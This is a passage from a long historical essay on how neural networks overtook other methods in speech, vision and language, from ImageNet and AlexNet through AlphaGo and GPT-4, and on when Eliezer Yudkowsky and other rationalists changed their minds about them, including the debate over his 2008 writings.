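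LeCun had a personal stake, and complaints about CVPR reviews were common. Khosla, Hoiem and Belongie note in *Analysis of Reviews for CVPR 2012* that many people surveyed after the previous year's conference were worried about review quality. But the three records and the tenfold gain in speed were measurable, and the reviewers evidently did not think they outweighed the method's faults. In the spring of 2012, vision researchers could still have given the same answer about neural networks as in 2005, while speech researchers would have given a very different one.

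### Why Fei-Fei Li built ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li, who became a professor at Princeton in January 2007, thought that vision programs had too few examples to learn from. She was not trying to revive neural networks. As a doctoral student, she had built a collection of 9,000 images in 101 categories and noticed that programs did better with larger and more varied training data. She then came across an estimate by the vision scientist Irving Biederman that the average person recognizes about 30,000 kinds of object.

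Li took about 22,000 nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and set out to collect hundreds of labelled photographs for each. According to Understanding AI, a mentor told her that she had taken the idea "way too far" and should grow with her field instead of leaping ahead of it. Many colleagues doubted that existing methods would gain from so many pictures. This doubt was reasonable for kernel SVMs, which were slow to train on large data sets.

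Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to label the images. They hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, and finished in about two years. When they presented ImageNet at CVPR in 2009, they got a poster session instead of a talk.

To attract attention to ImageNet, Li started an annual contest in 2010 with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. A program could name five objects for each picture, and its answer counted as correct if the right one was among them. This measure, known as top-5 error, doesn't penalize a program for also naming other objects in the picture.

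### The contests of 2010 and 2011

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the winning methods. A team from NEC won in 2010 with an error of 28.2%, and one from Xerox won in 2011 with 25.8%. Both teams' programs worked in two stages. First, the program used hand-designed formulas to describe small patches of each picture, for example by measuring the directions of edges, and combined these descriptions into one very long list of numbers. Then an SVM learned from these lists to tell the categories apart.

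So training was a convex optimization problem, and people had designed the features. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that nobody submitted a deep learning model in either year. Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was too hard for any method.

### The network that won in 2012

In 2012, Hinton and two of his students in Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a convolutional network that people later called AlexNet. It had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, the last of which gave a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. According to Thorpe (2019), it had 650,000 units, 60 million adjustable weights and 630 million connections.

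The gap between the last two numbers comes from weight sharing. The first layer applied 96 small filters to the image. Each filter covered 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it had 363 weights and one constant. The network used the same filter at 3,025 positions, which gave 290,400 units in this layer but only 96 × 364 = 34,944 adjustable numbers. If every unit had had its own weights, this layer alone would have needed about 106 million adjustable numbers, more than the whole network had.

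Even so, the network had about 50 weights for every training image. The textbook rule of 20 examples per weight would have called for 1.2 billion images. Krizhevsky and his colleagues kept overfitting down in two ways:

- **Altered images:** They trained on randomly placed sections of each picture and their mirror images, and varied the colours slightly. Without the cropping and mirroring, they wrote in a passage that slides from Hacettepe University reproduce, the network suffered "substantial overfitting" and would have had to be much smaller.
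- **Dropout:** For each training example, the program switched off a random half of the units in two of the fully connected layers. No unit could then rely on a particular partner to correct its mistakes. At test time all units took part, and the program halved their outputs so that the next layer received the same total on average.

Dropout has a similar effect to averaging a huge number of different networks that share their weights, but it requires training only one. Averaging had also been the main reason Radford Neal's small networks won the 2003 NIPS contest.

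Training took five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. The network's top-5 error was 16.4%, or 15.3% for a version that also trained on other ImageNet pictures. A team from the University of Tokyo came second with 26.2%, which meant about 9,800 more errors than the 16.4% network on the 100,000 test images.

Oxford and Xerox had error rates of 27.0% and 27.1%, so three strong teams using hand-designed features finished within one point of each other. None of them matched the 25.8% that had won the year before, although the categories had changed a little. The older approach seemed to have stopped improving just as the network reduced the error by more than a third.

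Krizhevsky presented the result to a standing-room-only crowd at a vision conference in Florence that October. LeCun, who had sworn off such conferences a few months before, stood up and called it proof.

### What was old and what was new

Hardly anything in the design would have surprised a specialist in 1998:

| Ingredient | Available since |
|---|---|
| Training by backpropagation | Popular from 1986 |
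| Convolution with shared weights | LeCun's digit readers of the late 1980s |
| Altered copies of training images | In use by the 1990s |
| Graphics cards that scientists could easily program | Nvidia's CUDA software, announced in 2006 |
| More than a million labelled photographs | ImageNet, 2009 |
| Rectifiers as the standard hidden unit | Studies from 2009 to 2011 |
| Dropout | 2012 |

LeCun's 1998 network had seven layers and 60,000 weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and a thousand times as many. LeCun, quoted by Deep Dojo, says that his group had devised several tricks to help large networks cope with small data sets, and that plenty of data and fast computers made those tricks "moot".

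Every contestant had the same photographs, and anyone could buy graphics cards, so these alone do not explain the win. Russakovsky and colleagues mention that a team from Amsterdam trained an SVM on a graphics card in 2011. But the team had already fixed most of its features by hand, so more data and computing could improve only the last stage, whereas in a neural network they could improve every layer. Duda, Hart and Stork had argued for this advantage of learned features in 2001.

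A reader of Understanding AI concluded the opposite, that conventional wisdom had been right all along, because the parts of AlexNet did not work until somebody combined them. That is true of large photographs before about 2009. But convolutional networks had worked on cheques, digits and toys with far less data, and on traffic signs with a graphics card but without ImageNet. They improved steadily with more computing power and examples, which was a reason to try them on a bigger problem.

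LeCun, Bengio and Hinton later wrote that mainstream computer vision had largely abandoned convolutional networks until 2012. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, Schmidhuber calls this misleading, because his group won a traffic sign recognition contest with them in 2011. Both descriptions are fair. *Object Recognition Using Deep Neural Networks* (2014) adds that two teams in a DARPA project used such networks to help robots avoid obstacles. Most of the researchers who had abandoned convolutional networks worked on recognizing objects in photographs, and they reviewed papers for CVPR.

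### Speech, then vision, then language

Researchers changed their minds one subfield at a time, as results appeared on each subfield's own tests. In slides from June 2013, LeCun (2013) dates the switch to deep networks in speech recognition to 2010 and the switch to supervised convolutional networks in object recognition to 2012.

Computer vision changed fastest. Twenty-four teams entered the ImageNet contest in 2013, more than in the previous three years together, and the vast majority used convolutional networks. The Oxford group's error rate fell from 27.0% with an SVM in 2012 to 7.3% with a deep network in 2014. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the best error rate in 2015 was 3.57%, compared with about 5% for a trained person.

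The vision researcher Pascal Fua told CVPR Daily (2020) that 2012 had felt like "a major tsunami". As a doctoral student, he had heard that neural networks did not work and that he should not touch them, so he had learned very little about them. Such advice can keep students away from a failing method, but it can also leave a generation of researchers unable to judge that method when circumstances change.

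Deep learning took longer to catch on in language processing. A network that could analyse both pictures and sentences won an award at ICML in 2011, but the older statistical methods remained standard. In 2015 Christopher Manning of Stanford wrote that deep learning had been reaching his field for several years but had only now arrived in full force. Words were a harder case at first because researchers already had good ways to count them, whereas individual pixels and sound waves mean almost nothing.

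### When an outsider should have changed their mind

A large change of opinion was best justified in August 2011. That month, a company's researchers cut the errors on a difficult speech test by a third, and a network recognized traffic signs better than people did. The two results came from different laboratories and involved different kinds of data and different designs. An outsider who followed machine learning could have known about both. Earlier results justified smaller changes of opinion, since each was either narrow or on a familiar kind of problem.

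A rough calculation shows how far opinion should have moved. At the end of 2008, someone might have given neural networks a 20% chance of becoming the standard method for speech and vision within ten years, or odds of 1 to 4. Results like those of August 2011 might be four times as likely if that claim was true as if it was false, which would raise the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. If the ImageNet result was ten times as likely under the claim, the odds would then become 10 to 1, or about 91%. Other people would choose other figures, but it is hard to find reasonable ones that leave the chance below 80% at the end of 2012.

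These results were weaker evidence about general intelligence. All the programs recognized things, mostly after training on very many labelled examples, and none of them planned, reasoned or held a conversation. If the results together were two or three times as likely in a world where neural networks lead to general intelligence, someone who had given that possibility a 5% chance should have raised it to between 10% and 14%. The results weakened one of the better arguments for doubt, that networks would stop improving as they grew, but only for perception. In October 2012 a person could still think that general intelligence needed something else, but it was no longer reasonable to dismiss neural networks as an old idea that could make no further progress.

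## When rationalists changed their minds, 2012 to 2026

By 2013 most researchers in speech and vision had accepted that neural networks were the best tool for perception. Far fewer believed that larger networks would lead to general intelligence. If Yudkowsky and his colleagues had simply taken their doubts from the field, we would expect them to have accepted networks for perception at about the same time, and to have doubted the claim about general intelligence for about as long.

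### After ImageNet, 2012 to 2015

Some LessWrong readers changed their minds early. One member with connectionist sympathies dates the change to between 2010 and 2014. The change came from the realization that gradient descent, with a few simple tricks, finds good solutions despite local optima when a network has more weights than it needs.

Another member wrote that the latest results suggested Yudkowsky had probably been wrong to bet against neural networks, and asked whether MIRI (the Singularity Institute's name since 2013) should rethink its approach. The answer was that MIRI would be at a disadvantage in any race to build general AI. It had few resources, and it needed a design that people could predictably make safe, while its competitors could pick whichever design was most capable. On this view, the networks' success was no reason for MIRI to use them.

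MIRI's director at the time, Luke Muehlhauser, reasoned in much the same way. In *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record of talks with the large charitable funder Open Philanthropy, he guesses that the fastest route to general AI is "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He compares safe AI to autopilot software, where engineers who need guarantees about what a program will do choose a very different architecture from engineers who only want it to solve the problem with little effort. So a year after ImageNet, he thought machine learning would probably reach general AI first, but he imagined a patchwork of programs rather than one large network trained by gradient descent.

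MIRI's research agenda of December 2014, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, hardly depends on how the AI is built. Its problems include how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove, and how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. The agenda also discusses how a system might learn human values from examples, but it includes no problems specific to neural networks.

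Six months later Jacob Cannell published *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* on LessWrong, the site Yudkowsky had founded. He argued that the brain is mostly a general-purpose learner and that deep networks were beginning to do what it does. This contradicted Yudkowsky's 2002 theory that intelligence needs many specialized parts.

### AlphaGo and the search for an alternative

In January 2016 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion at the board game Go. Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that this was a sign that general AI might be close, unlike self-driving cars or Deep Blue's victory at chess. In March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

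AlphaGo used convolutional networks, the type that had won the ImageNet contest, to suggest moves and judge positions, and combined them with a search through possible continuations. Judging a position resembles perception, but choosing a move is planning, which none of the successful networks of 2012 had done.

That summer MIRI published a second agenda, by Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky and two colleagues, about how to make advanced machine learning systems safe. One of its problems was how a system could detect that its training examples fit several goals, and query its users about which one they meant. Yudkowsky had described the same difficulty in *Magical Categories* in 2008, but in the new agenda it was a research problem for the learning systems that people were building.

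In November 2016 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who often debated Yudkowsky, wrote about "prosaic" general AI, meaning general intelligence built with existing techniques and no new insight into how intelligence works. He thought it plausible enough that safety researchers should plan for it. In 2008 Yudkowsky had told people trying to build general AI that they should expect to fail without such insight.

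DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go in 2017 without any human games. A single network looks at a position and gives a probability p for each move and a forecast v of the result. A search guided by the network then works out better probabilities, π, and the program plays against itself using those. When the game ends with result z (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), gradient descent adjusts the weights w to reduce

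(z − v)² − Σ π·log p + c‖w‖²

The first term makes the forecasts more accurate, the middle one pulls the network's choice of moves towards the search's better choice, and the last is the familiar penalty on large weights. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better moves to learn from. After three days of this training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

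Yudkowsky admitted that October that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He nevertheless counted the result in his favour, because he had argued in his 2008 debate with Hanson that a few simple ideas could make a program improve very fast, and events had gone further than he had argued. Hanson replied that one powerful tool for a narrow class of problems is weak evidence about how many tools general intelligence requires. Yudkowsky had a fair point about speed, but he used a neural network's success to support a theory of progress and paid less attention to what it implied about his old opinion of neural networks.

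MIRI then put much of its effort into avoiding neural networks. In November 2018 Soares, by then its director, announced a search for new foundations for AI that would be transparent from the start, as an alternative to methods like gradient descent. At the end of 2020 MIRI reported that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed and would no longer be its main focus.

The motive for this search was safety, and it followed from what Yudkowsky had written in 2006 about opaque techniques. But the plan made sense only if a small organization had some chance of finding a method powerful enough to matter before deep learning reached general intelligence. That is partly a judgment about capability, and MIRI made it five or six years after ImageNet, when nearly every large AI laboratory had chosen neural networks.

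### An unreliable recollection

A story about Yudkowsky's opinions in these years has circulated on forums. Bouchard (2023), in *When did Eliezer Yudkowsky change his mind about neural networks?*, recalled a Facebook group discussion from some time between 2014 and 2017. As she remembered it, Yudkowsky said the deep learning revolution had shifted his beliefs somewhat, but he still did not consider neural networks the royal road to general intelligence. She also recalled, less clearly, that he leaned towards symbolic AI.

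She repeated the story more firmly in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, and dated the discussion to about 2015 or 2016. One reader said the part about symbolic AI was made up and cited Yudkowsky's flat prediction in 2008 that such systems would fail. Another asked her to find the discussion.

On 18 January 2026 Bouchard added a correction. She had found her Facebook exchanges with Yudkowsky and with Rob Bensinger of MIRI, from around 2016 to 2018, and realized that she had misremembered important details. She asked readers to treat her earlier account as unreliable, so it is not evidence of what Yudkowsky thought at the time. The preference for symbolic AI was always hard to believe, given what he wrote in 2008. Doubt about deep learning would fit his later statements, but those are on record and can be cited without her account.

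### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

In 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a network with 175 billion weights that learned to predict the next word in a text. It could translate, answer questions and write simple programs when given a few examples in its input, without further training. It was a transformer, a type of network Google researchers introduced in 2017.

A few months earlier, a team at OpenAI that included Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, had measured how such networks improve with size. The measure L is low when the network gives a high probability to the word that actually comes next. For a network with N weights, and with enough text and computing power, they found roughly

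L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Multiplying the number of weights by ten therefore multiplies L by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, which is a slow but very regular improvement. The formula covers only the prediction of text, so a reader who fully accepted it still wouldn't know what a network with a given L could do.

Gwern Branwen, a writer well known on LessWrong, argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that networks would keep gaining abilities as they grew, and that this might be enough for general intelligence. He credits his early change of mind to following the deep learning literature closely and collecting examples of larger networks doing better.

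Yudkowsky was more cautious. In a written conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo in 2021, he called the success of the GPT models some evidence for Amodei's view, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction. But it did not convince him that people could match human performance by enlarging the design to 3 × 10¹⁴ weights and training it on 10¹³ samples. That network would have been about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3 and far larger than any then in existence. According to the formula, its L would have been about 43% lower than GPT-3's, given enough text to learn from. Nobody could calculate whether that would be enough to match a human, so his doubt was reasonable.

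Ngo asked him what he had predicted between 2008 and 2015 about the abilities AI would have before it became general. He said that nothing particular came to mind, and that he could not normally know such things from his view of the future. He had made few forecasts that could be proved wrong, so his record is hard to score and his change of mind has to be pieced together from remarks.

His doubts about transformers did not make him expect slow progress either. By early 2022 he put the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at 16% or higher, while Christiano put it at 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

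OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. On Lex Fridman's podcast later that month, Yudkowsky said he used to tell people that stacking more layers of transformers would not lead all the way to general intelligence. But he said that GPT-4 had already gone further than he had expected the approach to go, and that someone in this position should notice and say "oops". Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, and Yudkowsky said yes.

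This is his clearest admission about neural networks. He was correcting a forecast, no more than six years old, about how far transformers would go as people enlarged them, and he left open whether still larger transformers would go all the way. Critics often quote the admission as a confession that he had never believed in neural networks, but it is narrower than that, since transformers did not exist in 2008.

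In a TED talk the same year he went further, offering a "wild guess" that AI smarter than humanity would arrive after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". His range included zero, so he allowed that the existing approach might already be sufficient. By 2023, then, he no longer strongly held the doubt about capability.

### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Its thesis, which *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* quotes, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. The claim is conditional and gives no date, but there would be little reason to campaign against building superintelligence with current techniques if they had no chance of producing it.

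One of the book's main ideas, that modern AI systems are "grown, not crafted", is close to Yudkowsky's 2006 objection that neural networks are opaque. By 2025 he and Soares also assumed that people might soon build a superintelligence this way.

Clara Collier, who reviewed the book in *Asterisk*, finds it suspicious that the conclusion has stayed the same. She credits Yudkowsky with admitting he was wrong to doubt neural networks. But she argues that the technology now differs completely from what he imagined in 2008, and that some of the differences might make it safer. For instance, the most capable systems learn from human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking.

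Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI but was giving his own understanding, replied in the comments on the fundraiser that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning "was never a crux". In his account, Yudkowsky holds that any system powerful enough to end wars or greatly extend human life would be very hard to make safe, because far more possible systems are indifferent to people than care about them. He compares Yudkowsky's guesses about which design would come first to guesses about the middle of a chess game. Someone who can't predict the moves of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, can still be sure that it will win. Sabien adds that deep learning makes the problem worse, since even the builders do not understand the result.

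A critic answered that "hard to make safe" is a much weaker claim than "everyone will die". The critic argued that getting from the first claim to the second requires knowing how real AI systems work, so a poor record of predicting them is a good reason to be less confident in the second.

Sabien's account is convincing about the basic worry, which Yudkowsky held before deep learning and which never depended on neural networks failing, but less so about MIRI's work. If MIRI had expected neural networks to reach general intelligence first, it would have had less reason to spend 2017 to 2020 looking for a replacement for them and more reason to study them. The chess comparison also can't rebut Collier's point about human writing, because that point concerns what a particular kind of training puts into a system.

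### How fast the field moved

Leading machine learning researchers also had doubts long after 2012. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a half-joking Facebook post in which LeCun, who never doubted that neural networks were useful, wrote that any danger of an AI takeover was at least a few decades off. In 2017 Hinton told the news site Axios that he was deeply suspicious of backpropagation and that researchers should probably start again. Judea Pearl, who developed Bayesian networks, said in 2018 that deep learning's achievements amounted to curve fitting.

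In 2016, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed researchers who had published conference papers, asking when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Year | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
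| 2016 | 80 AAAI fellows | Superintelligence in 10 to 25 years: 7.5%; in more than 25 years: 67.5%; never: 25% |
| 2016 | 352 authors at NIPS and ICML | Even odds by 2061 |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | Even odds by 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors at six leading venues | Even odds by 2047 |

None of these questions mentioned neural networks, so someone who expected networks to succeed slowly would have answered the same way as someone who expected a different method to succeed. The answers were also unstable. When Grace's team asked in 2016 about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date to which respondents gave even odds was more than 70 years later.

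The typical forecast barely changed between 2016 and 2022, a period that included AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, and then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. Hinton left Google in May 2023 and said that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. Bengio shortened his own estimate that year to between 5 and 20 years. Yudkowsky's admission to Fridman came in the same few months.

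Hinton and Bengio mainly changed their minds about timing, since both had long expected neural networks of some kind to succeed. Yudkowsky had to change his mind about the approach as well, because he had doubted it.

Many researchers have not changed their minds. In December 2025, Bouchard pointed out in *Yarrow's Quick takes* that 76% of AI experts in one survey considered it unlikely or very unlikely that language models would scale up to general intelligence. LeCun agrees, and argues that a machine needs a model of the physical world that text alone can't provide.

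No known writing by Yudkowsky after 2012 disputes that neural networks had overtaken other methods at perception. He changed his mind about general intelligence at about the same time as the average conference author, and earlier than most of the experts Bouchard cites. Legg, Cannell and Branwen were years ahead of him, though they had no private information.

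## Borrowed judgment or separate error: the dispute over the 2008 writings

Since 2022, readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum have argued about what Yudkowsky's 2008 posts show. Gwern Branwen thinks Yudkowsky was wrong about timing, along with nearly everyone else. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, thinks Yudkowsky made a serious misjudgment that counts against him in particular. Others say that Yudkowsky was only attacking a bad argument, or that he had good reason to keep quiet about any method that looked promising.

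### A mistake about timing that nearly everyone made

In November 2023, Bouchard asked when Yudkowsky had changed his mind. Branwen replied that Yudkowsky had never denied that neural networks can work, and had objected mainly that nobody could make such opaque systems safe. Yudkowsky did misjudge how soon they would succeed, Branwen said, but so did Branwen himself and practically every other LessWrong reader who had looked at neural networks.

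Branwen was interested in neural networks in 2008 on the grounds that human brains are neural networks, so some neural network must be capable of general intelligence. But a person who accepts this argument can be 95% sure that networks will reach general intelligence eventually and only 5% sure that they will do so within 20 years. Branwen remembers the results of the time as astonishingly unimpressive. Even Schmidhuber, who readily promoted his laboratory's work, had nothing better to show than a win in a handwriting contest.

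This is a fair description of the mood, but it leaves out some evidence. By the end of 2008 a convolutional network had beaten an SVM by a wide margin on cluttered photographs of toys, and Hinton's group had done well at predicting Netflix film ratings. Another reader in the same discussion remembered Hinton's 2007 talk at Google as the first qualitative leap in decades, though also with hindsight.

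Branwen names Shane Legg as an exception to "nearly everyone" and gives partial credit to the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* predicted human-level machines by about 2028. Moravec had extrapolated the growth of computing power until it matched his estimate of the brain's. Yudkowsky later wrote that Moravec had predicted general AI for 2010. Readers objected that 2010 was only when Moravec expected a supercomputer to be as powerful as a brain.

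The difference matters because training takes much more computing than running the finished network. A computer only as fast as a brain would need 20 years to give a network 20 years of experience. To finish in three months, it would have to be 80 times as fast. If computers double in speed every 18 months, reaching that speed would take about nine and a half more years. A forecaster who started from 2010 and reasoned this way would have arrived at a date around 2020, or later if networks learn less from each experience than children do.

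Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that hardware did not constrain general AI at all. He did not think that networks were waiting for faster computers, so Branwen's explanation fits Branwen better than it fits him. In his 2023 admission to Fridman, Yudkowsky also talked about how far an approach would go, and he did not mention getting a date wrong. Branwen replies that neural network research has come in several waves, and that Yudkowsky doubted the latest one would lead all the way to general intelligence. Yudkowsky could have believed that a later wave would, but he did not say so in his 2008 posts on neural networks.

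### A misjudgment of his own

Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, compared Yudkowsky to the "grizzled old cynics" of machine learning, who had theoretical arguments that deep learning was bound to fail. Turner, commenting on Pope's post, quoted a 2008 passage in which someone builds a huge network, announces that intelligence will now emerge, and gets nothing. He called the passage "incorrect mockery" and wrote that this was possibly the most important prediction for someone who studied intelligence to get right.

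Other readers objected that the passage contained no prediction. Turner conceded that he had presented his interpretation as fact, and edited his comment. But he also collected more of Yudkowsky's remarks, including the one about being no fan of neurons. For each remark, he proposed comparing how likely Yudkowsky would have been to write it if he expected networks to work and if he did not.

This is a good test, but it leaves out the possibility that he had no firm expectation. Suppose that all three possibilities start out equally likely, and that he would have written such passages with a probability of 5% if he expected success, 40% if he expected failure and 30% if he was undecided. Given the passages, there is then a 7% chance that he expected success, a 53% chance that he expected failure and a 40% chance that he was undecided. With figures like these, Turner's quotations make it very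 unlikely that Yudkowsky foresaw deep learning, but they hardly help to decide whether he expected failure or was undecided. Some of Yudkowsky's other remarks suggest that he was undecided, such as his statement that 30 years without success did not by itself justify any conclusion.

Being undecided was still a kind of failure. One of Yudkowsky's defenders argued that "neural networks" in the sense of 2007 did not produce AlphaGo, because most of the difficulty lay in finding the right design and buying fast enough computers. He compared this to a more recent case in reinforcement learning, where for years everyone knew that programs should learn a model of their surroundings and plan with it, but nobody could write one that performed well. Turner answered that nobody expects general intelligence from experiments that have already failed to produce it, so being a fan of an approach means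 betting on where the research will go. The defender then agreed that the posts count against Yudkowsky's taste in research, at least about what will work. Turner had the stronger argument, since AlphaGo's convolutional networks descended from a design that LeCun was already using in the 1980s.

*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* adds that Yudkowsky also bet against neural networks through the researchers he hired. This is harder to dismiss as a matter of tone. But someone who expected networks to succeed and feared the result might have hired the same people to look for a safer method. One of his critics, who had favoured neural networks for years, granted that MIRI's research was a reasonable bet for at least one team, in case supporters of neural networks like himself were wrong.

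### An attack on a bad analogy

Several readers think Yudkowsky was criticizing an argument and left its conclusion open. The argument was that brains are intelligent and neural networks resemble brains, so neural networks will be intelligent. A person can reject this argument and still expect neural networks to succeed, just as one can believe a medicine works but think most people take it for bad reasons. One defender pointed out that a network built like GPT-4 but trained only to play chess couldn't do much else. It would resemble a brain as much as GPT-4 does, so that resemblance can't be what makes GPT-4 so versatile.

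*Failure By Affective Analogy* fits this reading well, since its targets are people who admire networks for being "emergent, just like capitalism". A remark Yudkowsky made in a 2010 discussion also fits it well. He said that all the work he knew of labeled artificial general intelligence failed immediately, but that this was a selection effect, because an academic with a good solution to part of the problem would call it plain AI to avoid damaging their reputation.

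The most disputed sentence comes from the post on surface analogies. Yudkowsky wrote that it was no use building a network and expecting it to think, unless it was "fully as similar to human brains as individual human brains are to each other". This can mean two things:

- **About evidence:** likeness to the brain justifies confidence only when the likeness is nearly complete.
- **About machines:** a network will not think unless it is nearly identical to a brain.

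The claim about evidence is reasonable, but the claim about machines has turned out to be wrong, because today's language models resemble a brain far less than one brain resembles another. Yudkowsky probably meant the claim about evidence, since he often pointed out that aircraft fly without being birds.

Yudkowsky's aircraft example supports his argument less than he thought, however. The Wright brothers' most important invention was a way to steer by twisting the wings, and they got the idea from birds. He was right that their confidence came from measurements, but copying birds had given them something to test. Researchers could take ideas from the brain in the same way and then test their networks.

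Another reader argued that the evidence from nature goes beyond a single resemblance, because intelligent animals have brains of many different shapes, all made of large numbers of neurons. A feature found in every case is more likely to matter than one found only once. This is a better argument than the one Yudkowsky mocked, but as his earthworm example shows, animals with very little intelligence also have neurons. The pattern therefore suggests that neurons matter for intelligence, but not that they are enough to produce it.

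Turner thinks Yudkowsky still reasons in the same way about human values. In a later written debate with the blogger Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky said that no amount of gradient descent on a huge network would produce an AI that resembles an evolved human with a childhood. Turner compared this to saying that a machine can't fly unless it is as similar to a bird as birds are to each other. A defender replied that Yudkowsky was talking about a mind that wants what humans want, so the equivalent is a machine that flies *as birds do*, and aircraft don't. The correction is fair, but it doesn't answer Turner's main complaint. Yudkowsky does not explain which features of human learning are essential to human values, just as in 2008 he did not explain which features of the brain were essential to intelligence.

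Yudkowsky's posts on analogies can be read as making no forecast, but in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* he told people building AI without a theory to expect failure. One critic noted that the charitable reading, that nobody can build an aircraft knowing only that birds somehow fly, is too obvious to have been worth a post.

### Keeping quiet for safety's sake

Two of Yudkowsky's defenders suggested that his public statements might not reflect what he believed. If he had thought neural networks were a promising route to general intelligence but nearly impossible to make safe, he would have had a reason not to advertise them. One defender therefore thought it unclear whether Yudkowsky should lose credit for failing to predict their success.

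Turner replied that under this theory Yudkowsky would have kept quiet about neural networks, but he wrote about them repeatedly. If he privately expected them to work, his mockery misled his readers and drew attention to a subject he would have wanted people to ignore. He could also have published a hash of his prediction, which is a string of characters that a program computes from the text and that nobody can use to recover it. Years later he could have revealed the text, and anyone could have run the program again to check that it gave the same string.

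Turner added that if finding such a prediction would raise our opinion of Yudkowsky's foresight, finding none has to lower it. This is correct, but the size of the drop depends on how common it was to publish hashed predictions. Suppose we start with a 30% chance that he foresaw the success of networks. If he would then have left a hashed prediction 40% of the time, finding none lowers the chance to about 20%. If he would have done so only 5% of the time, it stays at about 29%. Few people published hashed predictions in 2008, so 5% is more realistic, and finding none should barely change our estimate.

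Yudkowsky's own statements are better evidence against the idea that he secretly knew neural networks were promising. He wrote in his chapter on global risk that they had grown in power, which someone trying to hide their promise would have left out. His admission to Fridman also counts against the idea.

### The reasons side by side

If Yudkowsky borrowed his doubts from the field, his reasons should resemble the field's reasons. This table compares them:

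| Reason for doubt | Machine learning researchers | Yudkowsky | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training is not a convex problem | A common objection | Only a related remark in 2002, about gradients | Distinct |
| No guarantee of success | A reason to prefer SVMs | A reason to expect failure | Similar |
| Hard to tune | A common complaint | Not among his reasons | Distinct |
| Unremarkable results | SVMs and boosted trees did as well or better | No general intelligence after 30 years | Similar |
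| Past hype | A complaint in a leading textbook | A frequent complaint | Shared |
| Weak analogy with the brain | A minor theme: networks are just statistical models | A main theme | Similar |
| Opacity | A nuisance in medicine and lending | A danger in a powerful AI | Similar |
| Builders do not understand intelligence | Rarely an issue | The main argument of December 2008 | Distinct |

The two sides fully shared only one reason for doubt, the memory of hype. It was also the least technical reason, and anyone could pick it up from a conversation or an introductory lecture.

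Pope's comparison of Yudkowsky with the old cynics therefore needs qualifying. The theorists Pope describes expected networks to overfit if they had too many weights. Yudkowsky did not use that argument. He was as sceptical as the theorists, but for different reasons and about a more ambitious goal.

The similar reasons also had different implications on each side. A bank could avoid opacity by switching to a simpler model, while for Yudkowsky opacity became more serious the better the network worked. A researcher who saw a neural network tie with an SVM learned something about both methods, but the absence of general intelligence after 30 years gave no reason to prefer one method over another, because every other method had failed to produce it too.

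### Whether capability needs a theory of intelligence

The clearest difference is over whether a builder needs a theory of intelligence. One critic answered Yudkowsky with the example of the Montgolfier brothers, who built the first successful hot-air balloons while wrongly believing that smoke, rather than heat, made them rise. They had seen fabric float above a fire and kept experimenting until a balloon could carry a load.

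Yudkowsky had himself explained how something similar could happen in a neural network. In a 2008 post about Bayesian reasoning, he pointed out that a single unit with the logistic function can carry out an exact calculation of probabilities. Take the earlier example of a disease that causes fever and cough. If each symptom counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the unit needs these weights:

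P(disease) = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z = −8.30 + 4.39 × fever + 3.58 × cough

With both symptoms, z is −0.33 and the probability is 42%, the same answer as before. The weight for fever is the logarithm of 81, because having a fever multiplies the odds of disease by 9 and not having one divides them by 9. Gradient descent can find such weights from patients' records even if the programmer doesn't know Bayes' theorem.

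Yudkowsky guessed that logistic units often work so well because they "sneak in a little Bayesian reasoning while the designers aren't looking". He also thought that any makeshift algorithm that works will turn out to have Bayesian structure. This may well be true, but it undermines his maxim that a design will fail if its builder doesn't know that it will work, because training can put the right structure into a network without the designer's knowledge. In 2008 nobody knew how much of that structure training could supply.

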